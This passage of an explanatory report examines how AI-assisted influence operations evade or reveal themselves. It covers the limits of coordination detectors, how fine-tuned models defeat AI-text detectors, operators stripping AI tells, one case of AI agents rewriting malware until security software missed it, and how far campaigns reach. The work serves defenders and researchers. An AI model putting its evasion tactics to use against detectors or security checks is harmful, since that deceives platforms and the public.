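| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 on copied posts | 0.36 to 0.53 on paraphrases |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 if posts shared a link | No use without one |
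| Posting in the same two-minute periods | 0.95 to 0.97 if all posted within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 if they posted over six hours |
| Similar wording within six hours | 0.86 to 0.93 on paraphrases that named an invented group | 0.74 to 0.80 on vague claims |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one a day |

An operator can reword posts, stagger them and leave out links at no cost, so the first three detectors offer little protection against anyone who does this. Comparing the meanings of posts caught every campaign that posted four times a day, including the bilingual ones.

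An AUC of 0.94 sounds good, but it hides a practical failure. The detector measures the link between two channels as

c / √(n₁n₂),

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts each channel published. Dividing by volume matters because large news channels often match simply by covering the same events. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links.

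If every campaign post matches its counterparts on the other fake channels and nothing else matches, a channel with ten ordinary posts and four campaign posts a day has links of 4/14, or 0.29, and a score of 1.43. With one campaign post a day, its links fall to 1/11 and its score to 0.45. The median score among real channels was 0.14, and one in ten scored above 0.44. A campaign of four posts a day therefore scores far above ordinary channels, but a campaign of one post a day scores about the same as the most repetitive tenth of them.

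In the tests, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one fake channel at most. To catch eight of ten fake channels that restated the claim in their own voices, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real channels, or some 30 of them. It wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel, the detector based on wording wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Both detectors tended to pick out communities whose members repeat the same sources.

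A channel that gets this protection by posting once a day delivers a quarter of the messages, so an operator would need four times as many channels to keep up the same output.

None of the five detectors looked for shared reposts, the part of Schoch and colleagues' method that rewording doesn't affect. Accounts in real campaigns can also vary their content while still following shared instructions. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), a group of accounts reused videos with different AI-generated voices, probably to avoid detection, but attached the same hashtags in the same order and posted at the same times.

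### Language, identity, hours and output

Operators no longer need fluent staff to write for foreign readers. OpenAI described a campaign that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its users, who were in countries including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, mostly wrote their instructions in Russian to produce comments in Argentinian Spanish. Operators still make mistakes when they choose the words themselves or use a poor tool. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi launched an unnatural-sounding Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and within weeks its accounts were using a more idiomatic version.

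Translation fools readers more easily than it fools detection software. The meaning-based detector in the Telegram test matched Russian posts with English ones as easily as it matched posts in a single language. An investigator who searches in only one language would still miss half of a bilingual campaign.

Models can also add detail to a sparse persona. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had a model read up to ten of a real user's past conversations, write a short profile of the person and then reply to new discussions in that person's place. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, argue that accounts can now keep distinct voices for long periods while all pushing the same story, so that no single message or account looks suspicious. They simulated such campaigns with up to 100,000 AI-controlled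 accounts but did not test any detectors on them.

A biography can still contain checkable facts. OpenAI found that an operation aimed at Africa published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database had any record of him, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

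Software can post at any hour, as the Bangladeshi operator's script did when it scheduled videos weeks ahead. There is little evidence on how models affect posting hours, because nobody has compared the same operation's hours before and after it adopted one. People who direct a model may also keep office hours. OpenAI noticed that one group in China, which was drafting emails to American officials, used ChatGPT mostly during the working day, but only the company that runs the model can see those times.

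Investigators also can no longer infer the number of staff from the number of posts. In the Rudnev campaign, written instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, a Cyber Front Z commenter with a quota of 200 comments could have run ten accounts, while one person with a script could run hundreds. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents coordinated campaigns that produced thousands of posts within minutes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nobody there was posing as an ordinary citizen, and a burst of that size would be conspicuous elsewhere, so an operator who wanted to stay hidden would spread the same posts over many accounts and days.

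| Signal | Labour cost that produced it | Effect of a model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Writing each post takes time | Matching text disappears, but matching meaning remains in loud campaigns | Strong: tests with known campaigns hidden in real Telegram data |
| Language errors | Fluent writers cost more | Most errors disappear, apart from words that operators choose badly | Moderate: several exposed operations, but no count of errors |
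| Thin personas | Inventing a person takes time | Profiles and writing styles become cheap, but false credentials can still give a persona away | Moderate: working demonstrations and a few cases |
| Supervised shifts | Staff work paid hours | Scheduled posting can hide the working day | Weak: individual cases only |
| Volume per worker | People type slowly | Output no longer indicates the size of the staff | Moderate: exposed operations and one unusual platform |
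| Separate writers for each audience | Every language needs its own staff | One operator can write for many countries, but translated posts still match in meaning | Strong for matching, moderate for operators' use |

### Can software recognise a model's writing?

If a model's posts no longer match one another, an investigator might look for signs of the model itself. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested this approach with astroturfing in mind in *When Detection Fails*. They took 11,000 tweets that people had written before ChatGPT existed about 11 divisive subjects, including Brexit and abortion, and had models write tweets on the same subjects with the same opinions.

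The researchers used four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, first as released and then after fine-tuning (further training) on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning a model took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents to $26. Afterwards, the models' tweets were similar in length to people's and had about as many emojis.

The researchers compared eight detection methods under ideal conditions, in which the detector could learn from posts by the same model it was trying to detect. The best method correctly classified 99.9% of tweets as human or machine when the standard version of GPT-4o had written the machine half. Its accuracy fell to 71.6% with the fine-tuned version, compared with 50% for guessing.

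An investigator would normally have no access to a propagandist's private model. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was about 94.5% accurate with the standard GPT-4o and 49.4% accurate with the fine-tuned one. A detector trained on a closely related model instead of the propagandist's own could still be less accurate. For one of Meta's models, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the detector was trained on a version that differed only in having been trained on more tweets.

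People did little better. The 250 participants were right 61.2% of the time about the standard model's tweets and 53.9% about the fine-tuned model's. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day experiment on a mock social network in which participants were also poor at spotting automated accounts that changed their behaviour to avoid detection. Native English speakers did much better than others. Combining participants' reports with a program's predictions worked better than either alone.

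Trokhymovych and colleagues got more hopeful results. Existing detectors did badly on replies that the team's model had written in place of real users, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70. A detector they trained on such imitations reached 0.97, and 0.92 even on messages of under 50 characters. They also tested their detectors on real Twitter bots. The best one scored only 0.72 on single messages, but averaging the scores of each account's messages raised the result to as much as 0.99. Twenty messages per account were enough for about 0.97, because a person who writes one post that resembles a model's seldom writes twenty.

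The researchers acknowledge that those bots were easy targets, because investigators had identified them from messages that revealed they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues also did not fine-tune the models that wrote their imitations, arguing that imitating individual people this way takes too many resources to be likely at scale. Dawkins and colleagues' prices cast doubt on that. At 3 cents each, a thousand separate models would cost $30, though the operator would also need hundreds of sample posts for every persona. Nobody seems to have tested whether judging whole accounts still works against fine-tuned models.

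Operators evidently expect people to look for signs of AI. OpenAI describes two campaigns that removed long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI, from a model's text. The removal left a garbled sentence in an article on one Ghanaian news site, and the user behind that article had also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist. These edits may fool readers, but they probably do little against a good detector. Trokhymovych and colleagues replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in their test data, and their detector still reached 0.97.

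### Why AI text does not reveal a fake person

Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had helped with the text, and many genuine people now write this way. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 24% of American respondents had used AI to draft or proofread text and 26% had used it to translate. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about one in four web pages contained AI text in August 2026.

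The share of AI text is probably lower in political arguments. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 and found the least AI text in discussion forums. In the politics forum, it peaked at 1.28%. They counted only comments that their detector classified as AI-written with near certainty, so the true figure was probably higher, and it may have grown in the two years since.

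Suppose 1,000 fake accounts join a debate among 100,000 genuine users, as in the earlier example about co-tweeting. Every fake account uses a model, and a perfect detector flags everyone who does. If a share a of genuine users also write with AI, the proportion of flagged accounts that are fake is

1,000 / (1,000 + 100,000a).

| Genuine users who write with AI | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
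|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1,300 | 43% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 24% | 24,000 | 4% |
| 40% | 40,000 | 2% |

If the share of genuine users flagged matched YouGov's figure for drafting and proofreading, 24 of every 25 flagged accounts would belong to real people. That estimate is pessimistic, because someone who once had a model check a letter may still write their own comments. Flagging only accounts that use a model for nearly everything would help. If 3% of genuine users did that, a quarter of the flagged accounts would be fake.

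Real detectors also make mistakes. If the 71.6% accuracy in the fine-tuned test applied equally to fake and genuine accounts, the detector would flag 716 fake accounts and 28,400 genuine ones, even if no genuine user had used a model to write posts. Only 2.5% of the flagged accounts would be fake. The detector would also miss most fake accounts whose posts were written by a person.

AI text can still strengthen other evidence that an account is fake. If every fake account writes with a model and 24% of genuine users do, finding AI text multiplies the odds that an account is fake by about four. If other evidence already puts the probability at 50%, the finding raises it to about 80%. If there is one fake account per hundred genuine ones and no other evidence, the finding raises the probability only from 1% to 4%.

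Dawkins and colleagues point out that detectors of AI writing may wrongly flag some groups more than others, and that AI helps people write in a language they don't know well. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found more AI writing among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than among those in the United States and Britain. They also found that posts with more AI writing got slightly more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and had fewer links. If that holds elsewhere, genuine users have a reason to use AI more.

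Growing use of AI could also weaken the comparison of meanings. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram, with one language model writing the posts for 100 ordinary channels, and ran similar campaigns there. The meaning-based detector, which had been perfect against loud campaigns in real data, scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The simulated channels were so alike that their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real ones, so the whole network looked like a coordinated campaign.

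The simulation exaggerates the danger, because real people use different models and have their own interests. Its fake channels also published more ordinary posts, which hid the campaign better. But some of its ordinary channels repeated a campaign's claim in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them. This could easily happen in real life, where genuine people persuaded by a campaign may look just like its members.

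### Many operations are still crude

All of these problems arise only when the operator tries to hide, and many operators don't. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated text in every post from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese. Some of these posts came from accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese, which the researchers identified by their lack of kana, the phonetic characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese.

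The researchers removed emoji, links, user names and spaces from about 516 million posts, then looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. This test flagged 734,173 accounts, or 69% of the Chinese-language ones, which had published about 495 million posts. Over a single month, the same test flagged 63% of Chinese-language accounts and 11% of Japanese-language ones.

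These accounts showed nearly all the old signs of mass production. Half of them posted for less than two days, and they were typically created 8.9 seconds apart. Their posts were bunched into fewer hours of the day than those of other Chinese-language users. The most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, though only 2,327 matched exactly before the text was cleaned up. Very simple variation would therefore have defeated a search for identical text, but slightly better software found the copies without comparing meanings.

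Few of these accounts were engaged in political astroturfing. Offers of easy money made up 23% of their posts, and another 30% had no recognisable message. Only 0.038% made political claims, or roughly 190,000 posts in 23 months. A surge in November 2024 followed a change in how X pays users for engagement. It also came two days after a deadly car attack in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, but only three of the accounts' 207,534 text posts in that period mentioned the attack. The researchers suspect that the accounts were partly trying to inflate engagement for money, but could not prove it. Software can paste a template for free, so an operator who wants only volume has little reason to use a model.

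Political operators can be careless too, even when they have models available. In the campaign against Takaichi, OpenAI found a YouTube channel that had posted the same video three times, once under an English title and once under each version of the hashtag. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) likewise describes groups of accounts that posted from the same templates. Similar wording and shared reposts revealed coordination there, but shared hashtags, links and images did not.

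Ichikawa and colleagues' method can't show how common crude campaigns are compared with careful ones. It finds accounts by their repetition, so it would miss any campaign that had a model reword its posts. It also excludes operations that post mainly in Japanese, the obvious language for influencing Japanese voters. X had suspended 97% of the accounts the method flagged and 22% of a sample of the Chinese-language accounts the method didn't flag. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so nobody outside the company knows whether any of the suspended accounts in that sample belonged to a better-hidden campaign.

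## What still exposes operations that use AI?

A language model can write different text for every fake supporter, but the organiser still has to rent servers, register websites, open accounts and coordinate what those accounts promote. Investigators look for signs that supposedly unrelated accounts share an origin. Using a model also leaves new evidence, some of it public and some in the records of the company that runs the model.

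### A French agency's news network

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms. Each had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and spread them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

The operators had Claude write some original articles and rewrite others from real journalism. In every request, they specified the same output format, exact character limits, and three or four links to the site's other articles, which helped the site rank higher in search engines. They sometimes turned one news story into opposing political versions for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without the original context. They published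 the articles under the names of invented journalists. The sites took different political sides in different places, so Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling its services to whoever paid.

On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operators had only adjusted the tone for each region. Anthropic took this as a sign of coordination and found further links:

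- The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025.
- They ran all the sites on shared hosting, through a single deployment (one installation of the software) whose identifier led to one account.
- They had created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, as the sites were starting up, and gave many of them AI-generated profile photographs.

The three-minute gap would prove little alone, because real newspapers often publish the same news-agency report within minutes. Shared hosting would also prove little, because unrelated websites use the same hosting companies. The deployment identifier is much stronger evidence because unrelated newsrooms would not run on one customer's installation. The creation dates are strong evidence too, because if 250 genuine users had joined X at an even rate since it started in 2006, only about two would have joined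 in any two-month period.

These links identified the operator but not the customer. The network published 318 articles about Congo, which mostly supported its government, and most of the fake personas that followed the X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the country. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but it couldn't confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was in charge.

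### Can operators hide the links?

The agency could have used a different host for each site, spread the registrations over a year and bought old X accounts. None of this requires much money, but someone has to manage 70 hosting accounts, each with its own login and payment. Payments also leave records, which Latvian investigators used to trace some sellers of fake engagement.

AI may reduce this work as well. A Russian espionage group in the same Anthropic report used AI to choose domains, register them and set up the servers for its phishing emails. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Nobody has documented a fake crowd that replaces its websites this way, although the platform aimed at Malaysia regularly changed its accounts' internet addresses. Avoiding detection would also be harder for a fake crowd's operator than for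 a hacker, who can test malware against security software before using it. The operator can't check which links between accounts X has noticed until the accounts disappear.

Investigators can also read too much into similarities between networks. OpenAI found that two networks promoting Chinese interests had both posted images showing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, taking drugs. It decided that this did not establish a connection, since one network may have copied the other.

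### Refusals posted by mistake

ChatGPT used to decline forbidden requests with a standard reply containing the phrase "as an AI language model", and some operators posted these replies without reading them. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT.

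Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three news sites. The researchers identified 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the sites and named them the fox8 botnet, after one of the sites. The operator had registered two of the domains on 8 February 2023 and the third a day later, and all three sites used the same internet address. The researchers had started from the phrase, then used shared links and infrastructure to work out which accounts belonged together.

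The fox8 botnet mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Its accounts used stolen selfies, and most were over seven years old, so a search for new accounts would have missed most of them. Botometer, a widely used program for spotting bots, rated almost all of them as human. The accounts' connections were more revealing. Each account followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation, whereas genuine users differ widely in how many followers they have. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase.

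About 81% of the refusals came from requests for harmful, hateful or negative content. An operator can now avoid them with an open-weight model that complies, or delete them with a simple keyword filter, as Yang and Menczer predicted. A filter could also have caught many of the notes that a model left in DCWeekly's articles.

### Comparing accounts with one another

When an operation avoids such mistakes, investigators can still look for accounts that are too alike. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) says these methods assume that genuine users each behave somewhat differently online. The co-tweeting method looked for identical wording, but language models vary the wording, so newer methods compare other things.

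Comparing the meanings of posts works well on loud campaigns and badly on quiet ones, as the Telegram tests showed. In a loud campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis caught eight in ten of the fake channels while wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of real ones. In a quiet campaign, they wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence. They suggest also checking an account's history and who influenced whom, to distinguish a campaign's accounts from people it has persuaded.

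The program that detects fake accounts by how their behaviour changes from one session to the next makes more errors than its high average score suggests. The average precision and recall that Ariyarathne and colleagues report for 32 Twitter campaigns imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one genuine account in nine. At that rate, in a debate with 1,000 fake accounts and 100,000 genuine ones, only about 7% of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

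The researchers also tried the program on fox8, where its F1 score was 0.94. Two older methods, which compare reposts and posting times, both scored 0.99 there but only 0.53 and 0.76 on the 32 campaigns. Near-perfect results on one careless botnet are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on others.

**Shared traits and shared stories.** Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, look for groups of accounts that promote the same story and share suspicious traits, such as a recent creation date, unusual posting software or language errors. Accounts in one campaign tend to have these traits in common because the same people run them, often with the same equipment and procedures.

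Their program first picks out stories whose authors have unusually high rates of these traits. It then assumes that most accounts belong to one large, ordinary group and a few to small groups with their own habits, and estimates the probability that each account belongs to each group. It doesn't need examples of known fake accounts, and it learns from the data which traits matter.

Suppose 100,000 genuine accounts discuss a subject, of which 1,000 joined the platform in a particular week and 1,000 promote a particular story. A campaign has 200 accounts, all of which promote the story and half of which joined that week:

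| Accounts flagged | Genuine | Campaign | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined that week | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Promote the story | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| Both, if the two are unrelated among genuine users | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| Both, if 300 genuine users joined to promote the story | 300 | 100 | 25% |

Looking for accounts that share both traits and opinions works well for detecting campaigns. In tests on five campaigns from three countries, combining the two kinds of clue worked 1.3 to 4.8 times as well as using only one. It also worked 76 to 580 times as well as a naive baseline, but that baseline would have scored close to zero because campaign accounts made up well under 1% of the total. The method is less reliable when a genuine movement brings new people to the platform, since Smith and colleagues warn that genuine accounts can also share both traits and opinions.

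A campaign may post videos on one platform and comments on another. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), from a University of Southern California team led by Emilio Ferrara and Luca Luceri, searched posts about that year's American election from several platforms for networks that spanned them. The accuracy of such searches is hard to judge because, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out, researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform are coordinated.

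All of these methods detect coordination or similarity, neither of which proves deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that trends, memes and shared identities also lead people to act alike without an organiser. In their data on the 2019 British election, the researchers could identify coordinated accounts but could not tell whether they were authentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* warns that platforms could mislabel legitimate activism and that others could use the methods to suppress dissent.

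Automatic training can make these errors worse. A program trained on accounts it flagged earlier treats its false positives as confirmed fakes and flags more people like them. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that this could silence minority voices.

### What an AI company can see

Social media companies usually find an operation once its posts are circulating. An AI company may see it earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing plans. The three Iranian users whom Anthropic banned had used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to disguise their location. But they repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and job, and some of their documents carried their institution's name. Anthropic then checked these details against public sources.

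Internal paperwork can reveal an operation even if a model writes none of its propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior about the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research organisation concerned with the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They also seem to have written much of the published research themselves, so a detector of AI writing would have found nothing suspicious in it.

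OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other operators who were just as open with the model, having ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they were trying to avoid detection. In a separate case, OpenAI banned Russian users who wanted comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Those comments led investigators to a fake think tank with supposed experts and its own country risk index.

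Anthropic cannot follow an operation once its content leaves Claude, and has to rely on public research and other companies to learn what happened next. Operators also use several models for different parts of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each company may see only part of an operation.

When operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can see what they do with it. GoLaxy, the Chinese company with the "Smart Propaganda System", used an open model from DeepSeek, according to Axios, and outsiders learned of its work through leaked documents. OpenAI discovered the Chinese police teams, which also ran mostly open-weight models, only because one official asked ChatGPT to edit status reports.

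A large staff makes it likely that someone will put something revealing into a monitored model. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of doing so per year. With 300 employees, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For someone working alone, it is 1%. AI therefore makes operations harder to find partly by reducing the number of people who can make a mistake.

### The operations nobody caught

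Almost everything known about operators' mistakes comes from exposed operations. If 20 of 100 operations are careless, and investigators catch half of those but only one in 40 of the 80 careful ones, they will expose ten careless operations and two careful ones. Anyone who studied only those 12 would think that most operators were careless, although 80 of the 100 were careful.

The same problem can arise within a single network. The fox8 list includes only accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, and Yang and Menczer called the botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be less careless. Their figures also suggest that the botnet itself was larger than 1,140 accounts. The recent tweets of those accounts contained 1,205 refusals, or about 1.06 per account. If refusals appeared at random, at an average of λ per account across the whole botnet, then a share 1 − e^(−λ)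 of all accounts would have posted at least one, and those accounts would have averaged

λ / (1 − e^(−λ)).

If the accounts that posted refusals averaged 1.06 each, the average across the whole botnet would be about 0.11. Only about 11% of accounts would have posted a refusal, and the full botnet would have had more than 10,000 accounts. This estimate is very sensitive to missed refusals, and the researchers collected at most 200 tweets per account. If the true average among accounts that posted refusals was 1.5, the full botnet would have had about 2,000 accounts.

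Investigators can also learn about operations from tips and leaks, which don't depend on errors in the posts. Anthropic found the Russian speaker who ran the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which had investigated the station's links to the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company. Leaks revealed the work of GoLaxy and the Social Design Agency. Even if an operator leaves no technical traces, a former employee may talk or a local reporter may ask who pays for the station.

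Companies can also share what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that details published by Anthropic let OpenAI link an operation Anthropic had exposed that year to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The operators had apparently moved from one company's model to the other's. After the French case, Anthropic gave other companies the deployment identifier and a list of the sites and accounts so they could search their own records.

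Operations can run for months or years before anyone exposes them. The French network lasted only a few months, but Chinese police spread a dissident's fake obituary in 2023 and OpenAI did not describe the police's wider operation until February 2026. If exposure often takes years, many other operations are probably still running.

Outside help works best against operations with employees, suppliers or local partners, and least well against one person with a downloaded model. It also depends on somebody having time to investigate. Lawfare attributes the growing difficulty of detection partly to cuts in platforms' integrity teams, and Axios reported in August 2025 that the US government was pulling back from exposing influence campaigns.

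## Do fake crowds reach and sway real people?

An operation can escape detection and still achieve nothing, because a fake crowd works only if real people see it and respond. Reach is the number of real people who see a post, and persuasion is the change in what they think or do afterwards. A rough estimate of a post's effect multiplies them:

minds changed = people who see it × share who read it × share of readers it persuades.

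Suppose, using invented rates, that one in ten viewers reads a post and one in a hundred readers is persuaded. A post with 150,000 views would persuade about 150 people. A post with 57 views would persuade 0.06 people on average, and making it twice as persuasive would raise that only to 0.11. Language models can improve the writing and produce more of it, but neither helps much if almost nobody sees the posts.

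### The Breakout Scale

AI companies usually describe reach with the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, published it in 2020.

| Category | How far the content spread | An operation that used AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | — |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | The Malaysian election platform |
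| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar's comment writing |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The campaign for the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent figures repeat it | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None that OpenAI has reported |

Most operations score low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five cases OpenAI disclosed, in May 2024, scored above 2. A later operation, which OpenAI named "High Five", scored 2. Its operator used ChatGPT to write comments in bulk, aiming to flood comment sections on Facebook and TikTok. OpenAI found that most of the comments it could identify had received no replies, likes or shares, and none had received more than single-digit numbers of them.

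The scale rates content by the furthest point it reached, regardless of audience size. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts got single-digit engagement. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of category 4 because some Argentinian news sites had published its articles. Rybar's operation scored only 3, although one of its tweets had over 150,000 views. Neither score measures whether anyone believed the content.

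Defenders can also raise an operation's score. A denial from a fact-checker or ministry shows that a rumour had spread far enough to worry them, but it may also introduce the rumour to people who hadn't heard it.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

Rybar's operation, which OpenAI named "Fish Food", came close to being an experiment. The operator generated seven tweets in one request to ChatGPT. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared link to Rybar. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the fact that a model had written the text.

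| | Largest audience | Smallest audience |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Views per 1,000 followers | About 250 | About 69 |

The difference in followers explains most of the gap. At the smaller account's rate of views per follower, the larger one would have got about 41,000 views. X also shows popular posts to people who don't follow the account, which may explain some of the rest.

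The tweets were not randomly assigned to accounts, so the operator may have saved the best one for the biggest account. Some of the views may also be fake, since fake views on X cost very little, and the sample is only six tweets. Still, differences in writing are unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold gap in views between texts from the same request.

The same user generated comments for Telegram, where four channels posted matching texts. The second post quoted the first, and the fourth quoted the third, so readers would have seen what looked like separate channels responding to one another. A model can produce such an exchange cheaply, but the channels have to supply the audience.

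Even a well-staffed operation can fail to reach an audience. Chinese police were behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but no video OpenAI found on its YouTube channel had more than four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. A ChatGPT user reporting on the operation said platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, so OpenAI had probably seen only part of it.

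### Planted stories travelled further than comments

In October 2026, OpenAI described two operations that relied on other people's audiences. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", ran the Social Research Center, the sham research organisation whose employees didn't know who they worked for. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona. The Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", pitched articles on the war between the United States and Iran to editors under the names of seven invented journalists.

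The Russian operators also made forgeries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026) describes a fake recording released during Bolivia's anti-government protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial. In Ecuador, the operators spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

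Their most successful trick needed very little AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and talked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a wartime nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's professed supporters from entering the country. The operators used no fake crowd, but supplied a story that people with an existing grievance wanted to repeat.

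OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, its highest rating so far, and the Iranian one 4. It also found that the operators had taken credit for events they hadn't caused, so their own reports are unreliable evidence of their influence.

The Iranian operation tried both methods at once, placing almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets and generating batches of comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, as Antoniuk reports, while one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. But a follower count doesn't show how many people read an article, and CyberScoop notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some placements were also less impressive than others. One persona posted on the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand,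 whereas the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

Another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, gives a better measure of reach. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub about their new study of 11 invented stories, published between 2023 and 2025, about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. The operators placed each story online, then used influencers to introduce it to communities that would want to believe it, and real people spread it from there.

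The stories contained words that hardly anyone had used about Zelenskyy before. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of jewellery from Cartier, so posts about it would typically mention Cartier. The researchers measured the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained each story's distinctive word, before and after the story appeared. In the following week, the stories made up about 8% of all posts about him on average, up from almost nothing.

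If a million posts mentioned Zelenskyy in a week, 8% would be 80,000 posts, including those by people mocking the story and by accounts the operators paid or ran. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which were probably more successful than the ones nobody noticed. Even so, 8% is far more than any mass-commenting operation has achieved.

Linvill says the Russians are trying to change what people talk about, and that politicians may respond to what they think the public believes. An operation could therefore succeed without persuading any voters. DCWeekly, the fake American newspaper, helped launch the claim that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

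### Does machine-written text persuade?

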